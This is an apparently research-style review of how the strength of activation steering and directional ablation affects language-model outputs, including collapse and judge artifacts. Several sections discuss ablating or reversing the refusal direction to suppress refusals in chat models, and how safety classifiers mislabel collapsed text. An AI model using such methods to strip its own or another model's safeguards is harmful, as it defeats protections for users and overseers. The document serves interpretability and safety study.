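The most developed theory of how strength shapes the output concerns added vectors. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed what happens when an experimenter adds αv to an activation, where v is a difference of means and α is the coefficient. They worked with a much simplified language model and made four main assumptions:

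- Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts.
- Each context contains tokens from only one concept. A given next token has one probability after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
- The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.
- Each context has its own freely adjustable activation, and a single matrix converts it into logits. There are no layers or normalization after the intervention.

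Under these assumptions, adding αv changes each token's logit by α times a fixed slope, apart from a shift that all tokens share. The slope is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability after contexts without it. Tokens that belong to the concept have higher slopes.

As α grows, the probability of most concept words rises and then falls. A token's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its slope minus the average slope, where the average weights each token by its current probability. Increasing α moves probability to tokens with high slopes, which raises the average. A token's probability rises while its slope is above the average and falls once the average exceeds it, so only the tokens with the highest slope never fall.

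Suppose a vocabulary has only three words. "Fine" has a logit of 4 and a slope of 0, "sad" has a logit of 1 and a slope of 2, and "despair" has a logit of −3 and a slope of 3.

| Coefficient α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "sad" | 5% | 27% | 67% | 50% | 12% |
| Probability of "despair" | 0% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 88% |
| Probability of either | 5% | 28% | 76% | 100% | 100% |

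The probability of "sad" peaks at a coefficient of about 2.6 and then declines as "despair" replaces it. The combined probability of the two concept words rises throughout. An experimenter who tracked only "sad" would think the intervention stops working at high strengths.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the target concept's words always rises with α, and they describe its curve as S-shaped. Their formula uses a hyperbolic tangent of a function of α, but any probability can be written this way using its log-odds, so the formula alone does not make the curve S-shaped. The curve is a symmetrical S only if the concept's log-odds rise linearly with α, which happens when all concept words share one slope and all other words share another. When slopes vary within a group, as in the example, the curve still rises but can be lopsided.

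The theory also predicts that, near α = 0, the increase in the model's prediction error on its training data is proportional to α², so an intervention a tenth as strong raises the error about a hundredth as much. There is no term proportional to α because such a term would lower the error for small changes in one direction, and a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error. This argument doesn't depend on the change being an addition, so it should hold for weak ablation too.

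In real transformers with normalization, if the experimenter adds αv at every position with a very large α, the added vector is much larger than the original activation. Later layers normalize their inputs, so what they add stays bounded as α grows. In the limit, the logits are those the model would compute from v alone, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

### Why the theory covers ablation only in part

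For a single activation h, ablating the direction u at strength s is the same as adding −s(h·u)u. As s rises from 0, the output therefore follows the response curve for adding u, from a coefficient of 0 to −s(h·u). The length of this range depends on the activation.

Suppose the probability of an emotion word falls mainly as the amount subtracted rises from 3 to 5 units. On a prompt with a component of 8, most of the fall occurs between strengths of about 0.4 and 0.6, so the curve looks like a complete S. On a prompt with a component of 2, full ablation subtracts only 2 units, so the curve looks nearly flat. Adding a fixed vector would shift the activations on both prompts by the same amount at each coefficient.

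The component can also be negative, in which case ablation raises it towards zero and increases the logits of words that the direction favours. At the last layer, this follows from the formula because κ changes sign. Ablation meant to weaken a concept may therefore strengthen it slightly on some prompts, and an average over prompts would hide this.

Adding a vector can also give uneven results, for other reasons. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun tested added vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. A vector's effect varied from question to question, and earlier studies had found that vectors were counterproductive on some questions. Vectors were more reliable when the activation differences averaged to make them pointed in similar directions. Braun's explanation is that a single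 direction approximates some behaviours poorly. If so, ablating that direction should also give uneven results, though Braun did not test ablation.

The limit at very large strengths matters little for ablation strengths between 0 and 2, because the component is never larger than it was originally and so can't dominate the rest of the activation. With an initial cosine of 0.25, a single ablation would need a strength of about 4.9 to make the reversed component as large as everything else. As strength increased further at the last layer, prompts would approach one of two sets of logits, depending on whether their component was initially positive or negative.

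The assumption that a concept corresponds to a set of words is harder to fix. It is plausible for joy or mathematics, but a false statement may use the same words as a true one, and whether a reply gives in to the user depends on what the user said. For falsehood and giving in, the theory describes at best the tokens that commit the model to an answer, such as an opening "Yes" or "No".

### Curves measured in real models

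Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions by adding vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, lying, flattery and mathematics, to eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters. At high coefficients a few tokens dominated. When the vectors were added in the middle or late layers, these tokens usually fitted the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. Many other related tokens became more likely and then less likely as the coefficient increased, as the theory predicts. The prediction error was lowest at a coefficient of zero in every model and levelled off at large coefficients.

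The evidence for the S-shaped concept curve is more mixed. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts and used another language model to check whether the concept was present. They report that the curve was S-shaped more often than not. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and worse for early layers. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token, which interrupted the curve's rise.

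When a direction for evil was added to a small Gemma model, the concept's frequency rose, dipped and rose again as strength increased. The early rise came from loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had counted as evil. Asking the judge a stricter question removed most of this rise, so the dip was mainly due to the judging rather than the intervention.

Sampling can also hide the start of a curve, because the logits may change steadily while the sampled output stays flat. If the probability of a concept word rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, 32 samples will almost certainly contain no example of it at either strength.

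Other measurements show that the expression of a whole concept, and not only the use of individual words, can decline at high strengths. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) added vectors for 50 behaviours at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours ranged from punctuation habits to personality traits and imitations of scientists. A judging model scored each response for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The trait score typically peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. For a few behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, the trait score kept rising with stronger steering.

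The two studies' results may differ mainly because their judges used different criteria. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense. Bas and Novak asked theirs to rate how strongly a response displayed the trait. A string of joyful words with no grammar would pass the first test but probably score low on the second. The same underlying change could therefore produce a rising curve in one study and one that rises and then falls in the other.

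The coefficient at which a behaviour peaks can also depend on how many examples were used to estimate the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors estimated from few examples peaked at lower coefficients, while those estimated from more examples kept improving at higher ones. Vectors for different behaviours can also differ in length, so multiplying them by the same coefficient can produce interventions of different strengths.

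Comparisons between kinds of behaviour are less reliable. In the sweep over coefficients, personas such as pirates peaked higher than personality traits, but in the paper's comparison with ordinary prompting, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits and 67.1 on personas. The order evidently depends on which strengths are averaged. The distance between the positive and negative examples was also nearly uncorrelated with steering success (−0.045).

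Published curves for partial ablation are much harder to find, particularly for concepts other than refusal. In the closest example, Gong and colleagues removed attention heads, rather than a concept direction, from GPT-2 small in steps. Each further quarter of the removal lowered the logit difference by less than the one before, although the total drop was under a tenth of the original difference.

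For other concepts, full removal sometimes changes the output so little that there is hardly any effect to plot against ablation strength. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. They could decode nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that carried depth did not lower accuracy on those versions, but preventing the model from attending to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

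Sharma and colleagues also removed a few directions that encoded the distance between brackets, again with almost no effect. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy substantially, so the accuracy measure could detect damage. But accuracy counts only the greedy choice. In the earlier example, a strength of 0.5 reduced the margin from 3 to 1 without changing the chosen word. Because the model was almost always right before removal, its margins may have been large enough to shrink without changing its answers, and only a measure based on logits would show this. They also found other evidence that the depth and distance directions help compute where attention goes, so the model may use them in a way that removing them from the residual stream doesn't reveal.

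*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) measured refusal in Qwen3-8B at ablation strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20. Most refusals persisted at 2, none remained at 8, and the text lost coherence at 20. These strengths may not be on the same scale as s. If they are, a strength of 8 reversed the component's sign and made it seven times its original size, so the result is more about adding the reverse of a concept than removing it. The strengths are also too widely spaced to show whether refusal declined gradually between 2 and 8 or stopped suddenly.

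### Reversing a component instead of removing it

At strengths between 1 and 2, ablation removes the component and adds some of its opposite. According to the last-layer formula, reversal (strength 2) shifts the logits twice as far as removal (strength 1), so it should change the greedy choice on some prompts where removal reduced the margin but left it above zero. For example, if removal lowers a margin from 3 to 1, reversal lowers it to −1.

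Intermediate layers make this less certain. A unit that responds only to positive components already outputs zero at s = 1, so its output can't fall further at s = 2. A score that depends on the product of two components returns to its original value at s = 2 because both components change sign. Reversal could have a larger effect than removal, the same effect or a smaller one, depending on how later layers use the direction.

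In *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) compared removing directions (s = 1) with reversing them (s = 2) in five open-weight chat models. They applied both operations to the set of directions found by iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They also ablated a single difference-of-means direction at full strength.

Reversing the INLP directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference of means, and consistently more than removing the INLP directions. Using only the leading INLP directions kept most of the suppression and barely changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

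An earlier write-up of the project, *Removing refusal in LLMs* (2026), reported a contrary result. Rocchetti expected reversal to be stronger than removal but found that it was not reliably so, and it worked in only some of the five models. Reversal made predictions of ordinary text much worse in the Gemma and Qwen models and caused repeated text in Gemma. A safety classifier rated the reversed Gemma model's answers as safer, but only because they were meaningless.

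The later paper used fewer directions, which may explain part of the difference. INLP collects any direction that helps a classifier, including some that may have nothing to do with refusal, and reversal moves the activation twice as far along each of them as removal does. The number of layers could also matter, because reversals at successive layers can partly cancel. The write-up describes interventions at one layer, at half of the layers and at all of them, and Rocchetti acknowledges that the study did not account for how successive interventions combine.

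Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that removing the direction left the activations for harmful prompts between the harmful and harmless clusters, while reversing it moved them into the harmless cluster. They suggest that the model represents the absence of a concept differently from its opposite.

A simpler explanation is that zero may lie between the two classes. Suppose the average component along the direction is 5 for harmful prompts and −4 for harmless ones. Removal sets the harmful prompts' components to 0, between the two averages, while reversal changes their average to −5, close to that of harmless prompts. Reversal would then work better because it produces activations near those the model already treats as harmless.

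Affine concept editing could separate the two explanations, because it sets the component directly to the harmless average. If it suppressed refusal as well as reversal did, the position of zero would be enough to explain reversal's advantage. If reversal still suppressed refusal clearly more, that would be better evidence that the opposite of the concept has an effect on the model beyond that of the concept's absence. Tests at strengths such as 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 would also help. Under the first explanation, the benefit should level off near the harmless average, which is reached at a strength of 1.8 in the example with averages of 5 and −4.

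## Why some effects are all-or-nothing

In most language models, the next-token logits change continuously with ablation strength, because attention, MLPs and normalization all turn a small enough change in their input into a small change in their output. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they send each token through a few of many MLPs, and a tiny change in input can alter which ones they select. In other models, an all-or-nothing effect comes either from a steep part of a continuous curve or from a discrete step after the logits, when the model picks a token or a researcher scores the response.

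### Scoring thresholds

A scoring rule turns a gradual change into a jump when it applies a threshold to a continuous quantity, as greedy decoding does to the margin between two tokens. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, where they added vectors for 100 concepts to chat models. A judging model labeled each output as a normal answer, an answer that contains or relates to the concept, or corrupted text. A passing mention of the concept and a response devoted to it receive the same label, so the label would change in one step even if the amount of concept-related content rose steadily with strength.

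A rule can also make a curve steep by requiring many things to go right at once. Suppose errors are independent and a ten-step solution counts as correct only when every step is correct. Raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 90% to 99% then raises the share of correct solutions from 11% to 35% to 90%. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) cites a finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that many language model abilities that seem to appear suddenly are artifacts of the metric.

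If a jump comes only from the scoring rule, a continuous measure of the same responses should change steadily where the jump appears, and changing the rule should move the jump. Something similar happened when Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked their judge a stricter question about evil. Most of the early rise in the curve disappeared.

### Commitment during generation

Whole responses can also fall into two groups because each token depends on the tokens already generated. Suppose the probability that a model opens with "Sorry" instead of "Sure" falls steadily as ablation gets stronger, and the rest of the response nearly always fits the opening. At the strength where the two openings are equally likely, about half of the sampled responses will be refusals and half will be answers, with few mixtures. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the whole response will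 switch from a refusal to an answer at that strength. If this explanation is right, the probabilities of the opening tokens should change gradually even though the complete responses are of two distinct kinds.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and pushed the activation along the refusal direction at only the first token of the response. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens, which the researchers had not pushed, also tended to lie on the refusal side. The demonstration used one harmless request and a stronger push than researchers normally apply when they steer every token.

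McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, measured how far earlier text carries a response along. They added a direction unrelated to the question at every token that Llama-3.3-70B generated, so that an explanation of probability might drift into talk of standing and sitting. Occasionally the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. For 447 of these episodes, a judge scored how relevant the text was under three conditions, all with the added direction still active:

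- The model started with no earlier text. The average score was 8.7.
- The model continued from an on-topic passage that it had written without the added direction. The average score was 30.4.
- The model had just corrected itself. The average score was 54.5.

On-topic text therefore made further on-topic text more likely even while the added direction worked against it. But a score of 30.4 is far from full commitment. The higher score after a self-correction may partly reflect selection, because an episode counted only if the answer improved after the interruption.

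The decisive token can come after the first. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports the effects of driving single neurons at various doses. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B influenced which operation the model applied in symbolic arithmetic. No dose changed the response within the first six tokens, and larger doses did not make the change come earlier than the eighth. The next-token probabilities at the start showed no sign of the change, so a readout based only on the opening token would have missed it.

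A neuron in Qwen3-4B that influenced the language of the response usually acted on the first token, but as the dose fell towards the lowest one that worked, the delay grew from 1 token to 3, 8, 24 and then 96. The paper interprets this as a sign of a continuous transition rather than a switch with hysteresis, which would turn on at a higher dose than it turned off. Hysteresis could arise only through text the model has already generated, because within a single forward pass (one run of the model over the text so far) the result depends only on the current dose.

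Because of these delays, the apparent threshold can also depend on the length of the response. A researcher who generated only 32 tokens would miss the change that takes 96 tokens and conclude that the strength had no effect. Gao and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens, so some of the strengths at which they first saw a concept may be too high.

### Stable regions

The network itself can produce a steep change if its activations lie in regions where small changes have little effect, separated by narrow boundaries where they have a large effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such regions in the Qwen2 and OLMo model families. They took the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far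 the final activation had moved.

For pairs of prompts with very different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, the curve was flat, rose sharply and became flat again. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was close to a straight line. In the dissimilar pairs, the logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next tokens changed in much the same way as the distance. Both measures are continuous and come from a single forward pass, so neither a scoring threshold nor generation can explain the sharp rises.

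On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the rises were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

Their experiment replaced the entire activation, whereas ablation changes one component and usually moves the activation much less. If the concept direction has a cosine of 0.25 with the activation, fully removing that component turns the activation by about 14 degrees, and reversing it turns it by about 29. Finlayson and colleagues found that, along random directions, the output changed fastest about 90 degrees from an ordinary activation. Ablation can therefore cross a boundary only if that boundary is much closer along the concept direction than along a typical random one.

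Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models treat concept directions specially. They estimated directions for concepts such as gender, sentiment and wealth as differences of means, and turned activations towards them at an early layer. They then recorded the angle at which the change near the output crossed a threshold. For two directions together, they modelled the size of the response as

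R = F(w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ)

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of change along the two directions, w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them, and F can be any function of the sum. If p is 2, no pair of directions is special, because a mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as an equally large change along either one. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has less effect.

The exponent was about 2.3 for concept directions across six models, and about 2 for random directions and for the main directions of variation in ordinary text. The difference is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.3, a change split evenly between two directions needs to be only about 5% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect.

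This is evidence that the network distinguishes concept directions from mixtures of them, but it doesn't show that the response jumps. The exponent describes how two directions combine, and the sharpness of the response depends on F. Crossing the threshold doesn't show a jump either, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set it at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses, which a response that rose in a straight line would also cross.

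Work by Finlayson and colleagues bears more directly on why some effects are all-or-nothing. They rotated an activation through a full circle without changing its length, passed each rotated version through a few layers, and measured how quickly the output changed with the angle. They call a range of angles where the output changes slowly a basin. Two activations from ordinary text usually had a range between them where the output changed quickly, whereas artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared one basin.

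They then turned activations in Llama 3.1 8B along the difference between the means for English and Chinese text. The model's greedy next token was in English script throughout one basin and in Chinese script throughout the other. Greedy choice involves a threshold, but the speed at which the output changes as the activation turns does not. The two measures agree, which suggests that the layers contribute to the switch. For refusal, many positions had a deep basin around the actual activation and a shallow one on the opposite side, but this comes from maps of only a few responses.

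If the basins determine when the language changes, they should be useful for choosing how strongly to push each activation. The researchers tested this by adding the Chinese-minus-English vector to activations from English text. The table shows the percentage of greedy next tokens in each script, excluding tokens that belong to no language, such as punctuation.

| How the researchers chose the strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Other scripts, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text | Other scripts, web text |
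|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned vector | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| One strength tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Set for each activation from its basins | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each activation | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Using the basins helped a little, closing about 9% of the gap in other-script tokens between the tuned strength and the best possible choice on Wikipedia, and about 37% on web text. Some of this gain could come from adapting the strength to each activation, rather than from the basins themselves. The basins therefore predict part of where the language changes, but most of the variation between activations remains unexplained.

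Neither of these studies removed a concept's component. If ablation does cross a boundary between regions, then as its strength rises, a continuous readout on a single prompt should stay nearly flat, change quickly over a narrow range, and then flatten again.

### Binary and continuous concepts

A jump may also reflect the concept itself. In an online discussion of the refusal result, Arditi suggested, as a rough mental model that might not be right, that some concepts are continuous and others binary. On this view, sentiment is continuous because a text can be very bad, slightly bad, good or extremely good, and adding a sentiment vector works in either direction. Refusal seems binary, since adding its vector turns refusal on, and ablating the vector makes more sense than subtracting it to turn refusal off.

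If this is right, activations from ordinary text should form two clusters along a binary direction but fill the whole range along a continuous one. Removing half of a sentiment component of 8 would then leave 4, a value that a mildly positive text might produce. Removing half of a binary concept's component would leave a value that ordinary text rarely produces, so the model would have had little training on it and might have no stable intermediate behaviour there.

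The evidence on refusal is mixed. Rocchetti and Ferrara suppressed refusal more by reversing their directions than by removing them. That doesn't fit a switch that turns off at zero, though it would fit one that turns off at a negative value. Khindkar and Povarova's judge labelled more answers as evasive after their intervention, so a response can fall between open refusal and compliance.

Behaviour can also be binary when the underlying representation is continuous. For example, the component along the direction could increase with how harmful a request seems, and the model could refuse any request for which the component exceeds a certain level.

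### When averages hide abrupt changes

The opposite mistake is to call an effect graded because its average curve is smooth. A smooth average can come from prompts that each flip once, at different thresholds, as in the earlier example with four Yes-or-No prompts. The midpoint of such a curve is the median threshold, and its steepness depends only on how close together the thresholds are. The table shows two sets of prompts whose thresholds follow bell curves centred on 0.6.

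| Ablation strength | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts flipped, standard deviation 0.15 | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Prompts flipped, standard deviation 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Every response in both rows is all-or-nothing. The effect looks gradual in the first row and sudden in the second only because the second row's prompts are more alike.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Janiak and colleagues note that their median curves could have become sharper during training simply because the jumps for different pairs moved closer together. They also measured the steepest slope of each pair's curve, which doesn't depend on where the jump occurs. This slope increased too, so the individual curves did become sharper.

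Gao and colleagues found that the strength at which a concept first appeared in a response varied from prompt to prompt. To explain this, they treat the ideal direction for a prompt as the difference between its activation and the activation for a version of the same prompt that asks for the concept. A steering vector averaged over many prompts deviates from this ideal, and the concept appears at a lower or higher strength depending on which way the vector deviates. When they shrank the deviating part of the vector, both the concept and corrupted text appeared only at higher strengths.

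They also found that prompts with similar ideal directions did not have similar onset strengths (correlation −0.034), so a prompt's onset can't be predicted from the onsets of prompts with similar directions. Onset strengths may differ simply because prompts start with different margins between the original response and the one with the concept.

Gao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the share of responses that contained the concept at each strength. The share would follow such a line even if each response changed only once, as long as the strengths at which responses changed were evenly spread.

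Different prompts could have thresholds that are closer together for ablation than for addition. Suppose one prompt has a component of 2 along the direction and flips when the experimenter subtracts 1 unit, while another has a component of 8 and flips when the experimenter subtracts 4. Subtracting a fixed vector flips them at very different coefficients, but ablation removes a fraction of each component, so both flip at a strength of 0.5. If prompts with larger components generally need more subtracted before they flip, an average curve over the same prompts could look abrupt for ablation and gradual for addition.

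McKenzie and colleagues had a judge score each first attempt at an answer from 0 to 100. The scores had two peaks because most responses were either mainly on topic or completely derailed. For each added direction, they looked for the strength at which the average score was 30. Without an added direction, the average was about 90. If on-topic responses still scored 90 and derailed ones scored 0, an average of 30 would mean that a third of the responses stayed on topic, not that each one was partly relevant.

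The required strength also varied widely between directions. When the researchers calibrated the strength separately for each direction, the model interrupted and restarted 7.4% of its responses. When they applied the same strength to every direction, the average rate peaked at only 2.7%, because that strength was too high for some directions and too low for others.

The two peaks show that the effect is nearly all-or-nothing for whole responses, but they don't show why. The judge is probably not the only cause, since it did give intermediate scores, such as 75 for one corrected answer that was mostly on topic but brought in an irrelevant law of optics. Commitment during generation and stable regions in the network could each produce two peaks.

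### The Ignition Index

Rahbar's Ignition Index is an attempt to measure how abruptly information emerges in a model. It comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which a stimulus above some threshold suddenly becomes available throughout the brain, an event known as ignition. Neuroscientists have measured ignition as a steep S-shaped curve of brain response against stimulus strength. Rahbar fits the same kind of curve to the accuracy of linear probes at successive layers:

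accuracy at layer ℓ = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Accuracy rises from a to b and is halfway between them at layer ℓ₀. The index β is the steepness of the rise, which goes from 10% to 90% complete over 4.39/β layers.

Rahbar tested 12 models on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The average index was 130.0 for ordinary transformers, 111.0 for the looped model Huginn and 68.7 for Mamba, which has no attention. In the 11 models with a completed control, the index averaged 113.1 with the correct labels and 11.8 with shuffled ones, so it reflects real information in the activations.

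The size of the index is harder to trust. Of the 504 fits, 23% reached the maximum of 300 that Rahbar had set, mostly when the input was so heavily masked that the probes were close to guessing. Without those fits, the averages fell to 77.2 for ordinary transformers and 36.4 for Mamba. By the formula, an index of 130 also means that the rise takes place within about a thirtieth of a layer, which is too narrow to measure with one accuracy value per layer. Some of the gap between architectures may therefore come from the fitting procedure.

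A more basic objection is that how abruptly a concept appears across layers does not determine how abruptly the output changes with removal strength. Suppose that layer 10 alone writes a concept's component, and that the output is proportional to it. Probe accuracy would jump at layer 10 and the index would be high, yet removing half of the component would remove half of the effect. If many layers instead built up the component gradually, and a later unit responded only above a threshold, the index would be low even though the output would change abruptly as removal strength increased.

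Rahbar varied the strength of the input by masking some of its tokens, and predicted that clearer inputs would give a higher index. The results didn't confirm this, and several models had their highest values on heavily masked inputs. The test still measured steepness across layers rather than across strengths. Rahbar acknowledges that depth is an imperfect substitute for processing time and that probes measure what can be decoded, not what the model uses. Fitting the same curve to a readout at different ablation strengths would be more relevant here.

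### When the model itself has a switch

The researcher chooses the scoring threshold, and the model would compute the same thing without it, so a jump created by the threshold is no reason to call the model's mechanism a switch. Commitment during generation does justify saying that the model's responses switch, because the model generates each token based on the ones it has already produced. But the concept direction may still smoothly influence the probability of each opening.

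An effect would count as all-or-nothing if ablation moved activations across a boundary between stable regions on individual prompts. A continuous readout from one forward pass would have to change steeply over a narrow range of ablation strengths, and ablating matched random directions would have to leave it nearly unchanged. Finding two clusters of activations would not be enough, because later layers might respond in proportion to the values between the clusters, even if ordinary text never produces those values.

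Self-repair could create such a boundary by failing suddenly, but the backup heads responded gradually in the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied. The best evidence so far for a switch inside the network concerns language, where Finlayson and colleagues found basins that lined up with the script of the next token. They rotated whole activations, so it is still unknown whether removing a language component in small steps would cross the same boundary.

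## Damage from strong ablation and the controls that reveal it

A behaviour can also disappear because ablation has broken the model. When researchers fully removed the refusal direction after the last layer of the chat model Gemma-2-9B, about half of its responses to harmful requests turned into repetition such as "Here's the truth: Here Here Here". These responses contain no refusal, so a readout based on refusal phrases would count them as successes, although they don't answer the requests either.

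This degeneration into repetition or nonsense is called collapse. *Centered Ablation*, the source of the Gemma result, counted a response as collapsed if it was at least 200 bytes long and a standard compression program shrank it to less than 20% of its original size. Ordinary prose of that length shrinks to between 40% and 60%.

### How a shared component leads to collapse

Ablating a concept direction after the last layer disturbs unrelated text when the direction overlaps with the large component that activations there share. *Centered Ablation* measures this overlap as the absolute cosine between the concept direction and the average direction of activations for harmless prompts. For refusal, this overlap ranged from 0.02 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.47 in Gemma-2-9B.

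The overlap affects how much of the dose reaches unrelated text. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the overlap was 0.04, the average cosine between the refusal direction and the activations was 0.53 for harmful requests and −0.02 for harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the averages were 0.68 and 0.44, so harmless requests received about two thirds of the dose that harmful ones did at any strength.

Ablating an emotion direction can also disturb text without the concept more than text with it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction for happiness had an overlap of 0.37. By the last-layer formula, fully ablating it would change the greedy next token at 20% of positions in happy stories and 28% of positions in stories about sadness, anger or fear. Removing the shared component from the direction before ablation lowered the 28% to 9%. For anger, where the overlap was only 0.04, the same correction made little difference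 (11.0% before and 10.6% after).

The disturbance becomes collapse when it outweighs the model's own preferences among tokens. Ablation at the last layer shifts the logits by a fixed pattern f, scaled by the strength and by the activation's cosine κ with the concept direction. *Centered Ablation* defines a collapse index that compares the size of this shift with the spread of the logits:

collapse index = s√d |κ| σ(f) / σ(logits)

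Here d is the number of coordinates in the activation, and σ is the standard deviation over the vocabulary. If the index is far below 1, the ranking of tokens still depends mostly on the context. Around 1 and above, the ranking depends mostly on the pattern, and because the pattern is the same at every step, the same few tokens keep ranking highest. In Gemma-2-9B, the pattern favoured junk tokens such as "AnchorStyles" and "EconPapers".

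The index averaged 1.03 over harmful requests in Gemma-2-9B at full strength. It is proportional to s, so the other values in the second row follow from that average. The last row shows the measured collapse rates.

| Ablation strength | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average collapse index | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Collapsed responses | 1% | 20% | 50% | 83% |

If a readout counted broken text as the loss of a behaviour, the response curve here would be steep even if the concept direction had no specific effect on that behaviour.

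*Centered Ablation* treats an index of 1 as a threshold. It tested 144 combinations of model, direction and calibration prompts at full strength. The six with an index above 1 had an average collapse rate of 49.8%, compared with 0.6% for the other 138. But all six used Gemma-2-9B, so the evidence for the threshold comes from a single model. That model also collapsed in 20% of responses at an average index of 0.77, while Gemma-2-2B collapsed in about 1% at 0.90. Some prompts may have a much higher index than the average. The paper computed the index at the last token of the prompt, but repetition develops over the tokens that follow.

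There is better evidence that the shared component causes the collapse. Removing it from the direction lowered the collapse rate in Gemma-2-9B from 50% to 1% at the same strength. An affine edit, which leaves the average harmless prompt unchanged, also lowered the rate to 1%. But the affine edit still did some damage. A language model comparing answers to harmless prompts chose the unedited model's answer in 28% of comparisons and the edited model's in 4.5%.

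### Automated judges and broken text

A yes-or-no judge has to assign one of its two labels even to broken text. *Centered Ablation* compared two widely used safety classifiers on 240 responses from the ablated Gemma-2-9B, half of which had collapsed into broken text. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% of the collapsed responses harmful, while Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled 98.3% of them harmful. Their labels largely matched on the fluent half.

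A researcher who used only one of these judges could therefore mistake collapse for perfectly safe or perfectly harmful behaviour. Under Llama Guard, two versions of the refusal direction appeared to differ by 46 points in how often the ablated model gave harmful answers. The difference disappeared once the researchers stopped counting collapsed responses as harmful. A classifier made the opposite error with Rocchetti's reversed Gemma model, rating its meaningless answers as safer.

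Phrase matching also labels broken text as either refusal or compliance. *Centered Ablation* counts a response as a refusal if it is empty or if one of 21 stock phrases appears in its first 200 characters, so a response that just repeats one word counts as compliance.

### Fragile layers

The same intervention can be harmless at one layer and destructive at another. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) studied this for language in two small chat models, Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers). At each layer, Srivastav found the main direction of variation that best separated English text from Chinese or Spanish text, then added that direction at that layer alone, scaled to a multiple of the average distance between the two languages. Srivastav separately mapped how much of the output was in the target language and how repetitive it was.

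In Qwen, turning English responses into Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23. At layer 24, the last, nearly all of the output was Chinese at every strength above zero, but Srivastav describes it as degenerate repetition. Llama's output broke down in the same way at its last layer. Ranking Qwen's layers only by the share of Chinese characters would have put layer 24 first.

The last layer was still usable at a low strength, though. Srivastav also lists layer 24 with a coefficient of 0.5 among the best settings, with 98% Chinese characters and a repetition score of 0.036, slightly less repetition than the 0.043 at layer 17 with a coefficient of 3. The last layer may therefore have a much narrower range of usable strengths. This would fit the mechanism behind the collapse index, since a vector added there shifts the logits directly and no later layer can counteract it.

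Middle layers can tolerate much larger changes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* added its derailment direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model, using vectors about as long as the typical activation there, and the text stayed fluent. But the model was far larger than Srivastav's and the concept was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

An intervention can have little effect at a layer without damaging the model's output. Switching Qwen's responses from English to Chinese was difficult at layer 12, where a coefficient of 3 produced a fluent English response in Srivastav's example. The usable layers also varied with the language pair, and English responses became Spanish most readily at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21.

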